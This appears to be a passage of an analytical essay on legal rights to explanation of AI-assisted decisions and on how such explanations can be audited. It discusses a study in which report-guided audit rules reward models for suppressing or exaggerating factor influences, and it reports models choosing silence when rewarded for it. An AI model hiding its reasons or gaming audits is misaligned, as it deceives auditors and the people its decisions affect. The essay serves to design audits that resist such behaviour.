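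Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to explanation for certain decisions that people make with the help of AI. In the text reproduced by DATUREX, the person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, the right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply.

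The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If Mara lived in the EU, she could demand an explanation from the benefits office but not from the company that built the model. The office would have to get what it needs from the provider by contract.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already give the same right. A commentary that AlgoSoc published before the court's judgment argues that Article 86 has limitations but can still help protect individuals, even if the data protection rules already contain a right to explanation. Article 86 probably adds most where a person makes the final decision, because the data protection rules concern decisions based solely on automated processing. Mara's caseworker reads the model's recommendation and signs the letter herself, so those rules may well not cover Mara's case.

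The right's start date is less certain. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86* page, which reproduces the amended Act, places the right among the Act's remedies, in a different chapter from those duties, so it may already apply. A deployer could still argue that a right about high-risk systems does not apply until the rest of the high-risk rules do.

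Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" but doesn't expressly require them to be accurate. Accuracy is probably implied, because a false account of the main elements of a decision could hardly count as an explanation of it. But the article doesn't oblige anyone to test the explanation. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. People would need evidence as well as reasons to do that.

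American lenders have owed applicants reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons. The official commentary requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2022 circular that this applies equally to lenders that use opaque algorithms. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bureau later withdrew the circular, though that did not repeal the regulation.

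So the American reasons must be true, but they can leave out almost all the detail. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. If Mara applied for a loan, she could receive that notice, accurate as written, and still not learn that the problem was two months in another city. She would also have no way to test from the notice whether the reason is true. A provider whose customers face only this duty has good reason to help them produce accurate labels, but little reason to help them produce arguments.

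### Explanations from an interested party

Legal duties matter because the party that writes the explanation often has an interest in what it contains. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial contexts. A company that builds a skin-cancer detector and the doctors who use it both want to find its mistakes, so the company gains by explaining the detector well. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to sue, so it gains by giving one that the applicant can't contest.

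Bordt and colleagues examine standard tools that explain a single decision by a machine-learning model after it is made, for example by estimating how much income or age contributed. Many such explanations can fit the same decision. A bank that uses these tools to explain a refusal chooses the tool and its settings, so it can pick the explanation that suits it without stating anything demonstrably false. A language model gives the bank even more explanations to choose from, because it can write any number of fluent arguments for the same refusal.

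They also argue that testing the explanations would not help much, because an examiner with enough access to test whether an explanation is accurate could use the same access to test the decisions for discrimination directly. They conclude that a society unwilling to trust the bank's discretion should forbid opaque models for such decisions and require simple ones.

This goes too far for decisions like Mara's. A caseworker can check her explanation's claims about a lease and a rule, whatever the provider's motives. Where the rules leave discretion, Bordt and colleagues are largely right that tests on the decisions are better evidence. Even there, an explanation isn't quite redundant, because it commits the bank to a claim. An examiner who reads that income was decisive can test that specific claim, and the bank is accountable if the claim fails the test.

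A single applicant usually can't run that test. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) examines whether many people could pool their decisions and explanations to look for contradictions. If a bank tells one applicant that an income of $28,000 was too low, but has approved a very similar applicant on $26,000, one of its explanations is suspect. The method works only if enough people fall within the range of cases each explanation is meant to cover. When files contain dozens of facts, few applicants closely resemble each other, so explanations that cover only very similar cases are the hardest to check this way.

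People can still embarrass a provider by comparing its explanations. In a 2025 Jotwell review, Nicholson Price discusses Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen's argument that simplified explanations of complex models are "insincere" because they give a reason the system might have had, not necessarily the real one. Applicants who share their letters may find that the same organisation gave them incompatible rules, which would make them trust it less. That risk gives a provider some reason to keep its explanations consistent with each other, which is easier than making them true.

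### How an audit rule can reward silence

Auditors can rarely test everything. Zhang and colleagues show that the way they choose what to test can teach a model to hide its reasons. In their set-up, a model reports a number $p_j$ between 0 and 1 for each factor in a file. An honest model reports the factor's true influence $\Delta_j$, the probability that replacing the factor changes the answer. If the auditor picks that factor, it estimates the influence from *n* altered files and subtracts the squared difference between this estimate and $p_j$ from the model's score. The expected penalty is

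$$(p_j-\Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

The first term penalizes a false report. The second is the square of the estimate's standard error, a penalty due to chance that applies even to a truthful report. If the auditor chooses factors without looking at the report, the model can't affect the second term, so it does best by reporting truthfully.

A sensible-looking alternative is to concentrate on whatever the model calls important. With a budget of *k* audits, the chance of auditing factor *j* is then

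$$k\,\frac{p_j}{\sum_l p_l}$$

The model can now avoid the second penalty by reporting less. Zhang and colleagues assume that a report of all zeros triggers no audits under this rule, so such a report scores 0, the best possible score.

For example, a file might have two factors, each with a true influence of 0.5, and an auditor might be able to check one of them with three queries. The chance penalty is then 0.25/3, or 0.083. An honest model receives only this penalty, whichever factor the auditor picks. A model that reports zero for both factors is wrong by 0.5 on either one, so its penalty is 0.5² + 0.083 = 0.333.

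| How the auditor chooses | Honest report | All-zero report |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reported importance | −0.083 | 0 |
| Without looking at the report | −0.083 | −0.333 |
| A quarter of the budget fixed in advance, the rest by the report | −0.083 | −0.083 |

In the mixed rule, the auditor fixes a share α of the budget in advance, spreads it evenly over the factors, and lets the report guide the rest. A silent model then faces an audit only with probability α and scores −0.333α. Honesty beats silence when α is more than a quarter. Zhang and colleagues' general formula for the threshold agrees. With *m* factors and $c_j$ as the chance penalty for factor *j*, it is

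$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1+B}, \qquad B = \frac{\left(\sum_j \Delta_j\right)\left(\sum_j \Delta_j^2\right)}{m\sum_j \Delta_j c_j}$$

Here *B* is (1 × 0.5)/(2 × 0.083) = 3, so the threshold is 1/4.

Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing about 10% of the budget in advance, which was enough in almost all the cases they tested. It would not be enough here, since a model would lose only 0.033 by staying silent. The results probably differ because most of the influences they measured were close to 0 or 1, where chance plays little part. In their example of a hiring decision, every true influence is exactly 0 or 1. Honesty then scores 0 under the report-guided rule, the same as silence, so a model would have no reason to prefer silence, although they present the example as one where it would.

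The theorem compares honesty only with complete silence. A real wrongdoer would more likely leave out just one embarrassing factor. Suppose punctuality always decides the answer, with an influence of 1, and race has an influence of 0.04. With one audit, three queries and 10% of the budget fixed, an honest report scores −0.0011 on average and a report that omits race scores −0.0007. The honest report scores higher only if the auditor fixes more than 38% of the budget. If the auditor makes 100 queries for the chosen factor instead of three, 2% is enough. For weak influences, thorough tests matter at least as much as unpredictable ones.

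Rewarding the model for disclosure creates the opposite problem. If the auditor adds a bonus of 0.25 for each reported factor that it checks, a model can report an influence of 0.3 for a factor that has none, lose 0.09 for the error, and still have a net gain of 0.16. Such reports resemble the padded explanations in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments.

Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions on 4,000 sets of measured influences, with a program that always chose the highest-scoring report. Under the report-guided rule, the program reported zero for 36.9% of all factors, although these had some influence, and reported the other 63.1% accurately. With a bonus, it exaggerated 63.1% of factors, the same share, which suggests that these had no influence and that the report-guided rule had led it to report zero for every factor that did. When the auditor ignored the report, the program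 always reported accurately.

Actual language models behaved less strategically. Five Qwen and DeepSeek models chose from a menu of possible reports. When the menu showed each report's expected reward, they nearly always chose the report with the highest reward, whether that meant staying silent or being honest, but this mostly tests whether a model can find the largest number. When they had only a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less, though they moved in the predicted direction over repeated rounds with feedback.

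A badly designed test can also make an honest model look dishonest. In one published case, Helen fails the maths part of an interview, John does well, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John is good at maths. The model reported that gender had no influence, but its answer changed when the test altered gender, and Zhang and colleagues count this as suppression. But if the test swapped the two names, Helen became the one who did well, and even an unbiased model should have changed its answer.

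### From models to companies

Zhang and colleagues studied what models report, but a company faces a similar choice when it discloses risks to an auditor. If auditors mostly investigate the problems a company lists, and an investigation costs money even when the company has been honest, the company can save money by listing fewer problems. The same remedy applies, which is that auditors should choose some of what they will investigate before they read the company's account.

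Silence is riskier for a real company than it is in the paper's game. An auditor who received a blank report would be suspicious, whereas the paper's rule takes no action against a company that submits one. A real company also faces consequences outside the audit, because an employee, a journalist or a court may reveal what it left out.

Other differences make silence more attractive. In the theory, the model has access to each factor's true influence. A company has to pay for experiments to measure it, and a record of a harmful result may later be used against the company, so it may prefer not to run them. The company also helps to decide what counts as a factor. If it groups race with name, school and address under "applicant background", it can report the group's influence without revealing the influence of race. An audit score is also worth very little compared with the profits from a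 large contract, so honest disclosure needs larger rewards or penalties than those in the game.

### Comparing the remedies

**Random audits** directly address selective silence, and the queries needn't be expensive. Testing for a 4% influence takes 74 queries per factor, so an auditor could test 20 factors in one file with 1,480 queries. Interpreting the changes takes more work, and the auditor needs the provider's permission to run the queries.

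The auditor also has to be independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits partly by what the auditing system shares with the system it examines. An auditor that relies on the provider's own model may miss the same errors as that model, and there is less reason to expect this from one that shares no trained component with it. Under the protocol, a named person has to sign the audit opinion, and auditors should publish both their detection rate and their false-alarm rate, where these have been measured, because an auditor could catch every problem by flagging everything.

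**Liability** makes the penalty large enough to matter. If hiding an influence is worth $1 million to a provider and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter it. Courts can also force disclosure. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and lets courts order a defendant to produce evidence. But it compensates only for injury, property damage and loss of data, so it would not help Mara recover a benefit she was wrongly refused. Liability can also discourage clear explanations, because lawyers will advise a company to write as little as possible that a claimant could quote. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to make a missing or vague explanation at least as risky for the company as a clear one that proves wrong.

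**Procurement terms** let a large buyer demand what the law doesn't require. A benefits agency could require the provider to keep each model version available until the appeal deadline has passed, permit tests with altered files, and let the agency publish the results. It could pay part of the price only if caseworkers reject most of the wrong explanations in a blind trial. This would address the lemons problem, because part of the payment would depend on measured performance rather than the provider's promises.

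Governments buy enough AI for such terms to matter. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an inventory in which US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly. If this reform were adopted, agencies would have a legal reason to choose providers that allow audits, but no provider can count on that yet.

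Buyers would also need a way to compare offers. Konrad and colleagues propose Verification Coverage, which records whether a particular use of a model has each of six features:

- a defined area of use
- some way to check the outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named organisation that is responsible
- a way for affected people to get reasons and appeal
- set conditions for withdrawing the system

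A use fails if it lacks any one required feature, however good the others are. If $v_i$ is 1 when feature *i* is present and documented and 0 otherwise, the overall result is $\min_i v_i$.

The minimum prevents a provider from making up for a missing appeals process with a high benchmark score. It is also very strict. Konrad and colleagues rate the existing rules in five fields, from medicine to criminal justice, and find at least one weak feature in every field. In credit, they rate reasons and appeals highly but monitoring poorly. Because each feature counts as present or absent, an office could pass with a well-documented appeals process that sends people false reasons. The measure would be more useful for explanations if the second feature required a measured rate of false acceptance.

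Independent access lets outsiders examine more than a model's answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors can produce more reliable explanations if they can examine a model's internal workings. It also notes that developers mostly evaluate their own systems and choose what to publish. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) measures the problem as an "audit gap" between the access needed to produce the evidence a rule requires and the access an independent verifier has. Giving auditors controlled access would close some gaps, but others would remain because current tools can't extract the evidence from a model.

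To check Mara's explanation, the office needs little more than her records and permission to resubmit her file, but developers who want to rule out a hidden motive need far more access. Access also has to continue after the audit, because the provider can change the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that each finding carry an expiry date and that auditors revisit it when a change to the system undermines the finding's assumptions.

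Cryptographic proofs could show whether the provider used the model that the auditor examined. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then supplies a proof that a model with those weights produced this output from this input. *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, from projectvail's newsletter, describes such proofs of inference. They would let a provider protect its trade secrets and still show that it hadn't switched to a cheaper model. For large models, though, producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer.

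A cheaper method is to run the model on a secure chip that certifies what it ran. The certificate is only as trustworthy as the chip and its manufacturer, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* lists a compromised chip among the threats to an audit.

Such a proof establishes that the model wrote the explanation, but not that the explanation is true, so a provider could attach a valid proof to every false explanation its model produces. If the model writes that Mara's postcode played no part, the proof doesn't establish that this is true, that the lease is genuine or that two years in total amounts to continuous residence.

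Proofs are more useful when combined with random audits. The provider would have to commit to a model before learning which altered versions of Mara's file the auditor had chosen, and then prove that this model answered each one. The auditor would also need proofs for ordinary decisions, to be sure that the office's applicants got the same model. Together, these proofs would stop the provider from running a better-behaved model for the auditor, without giving the auditor the weights.
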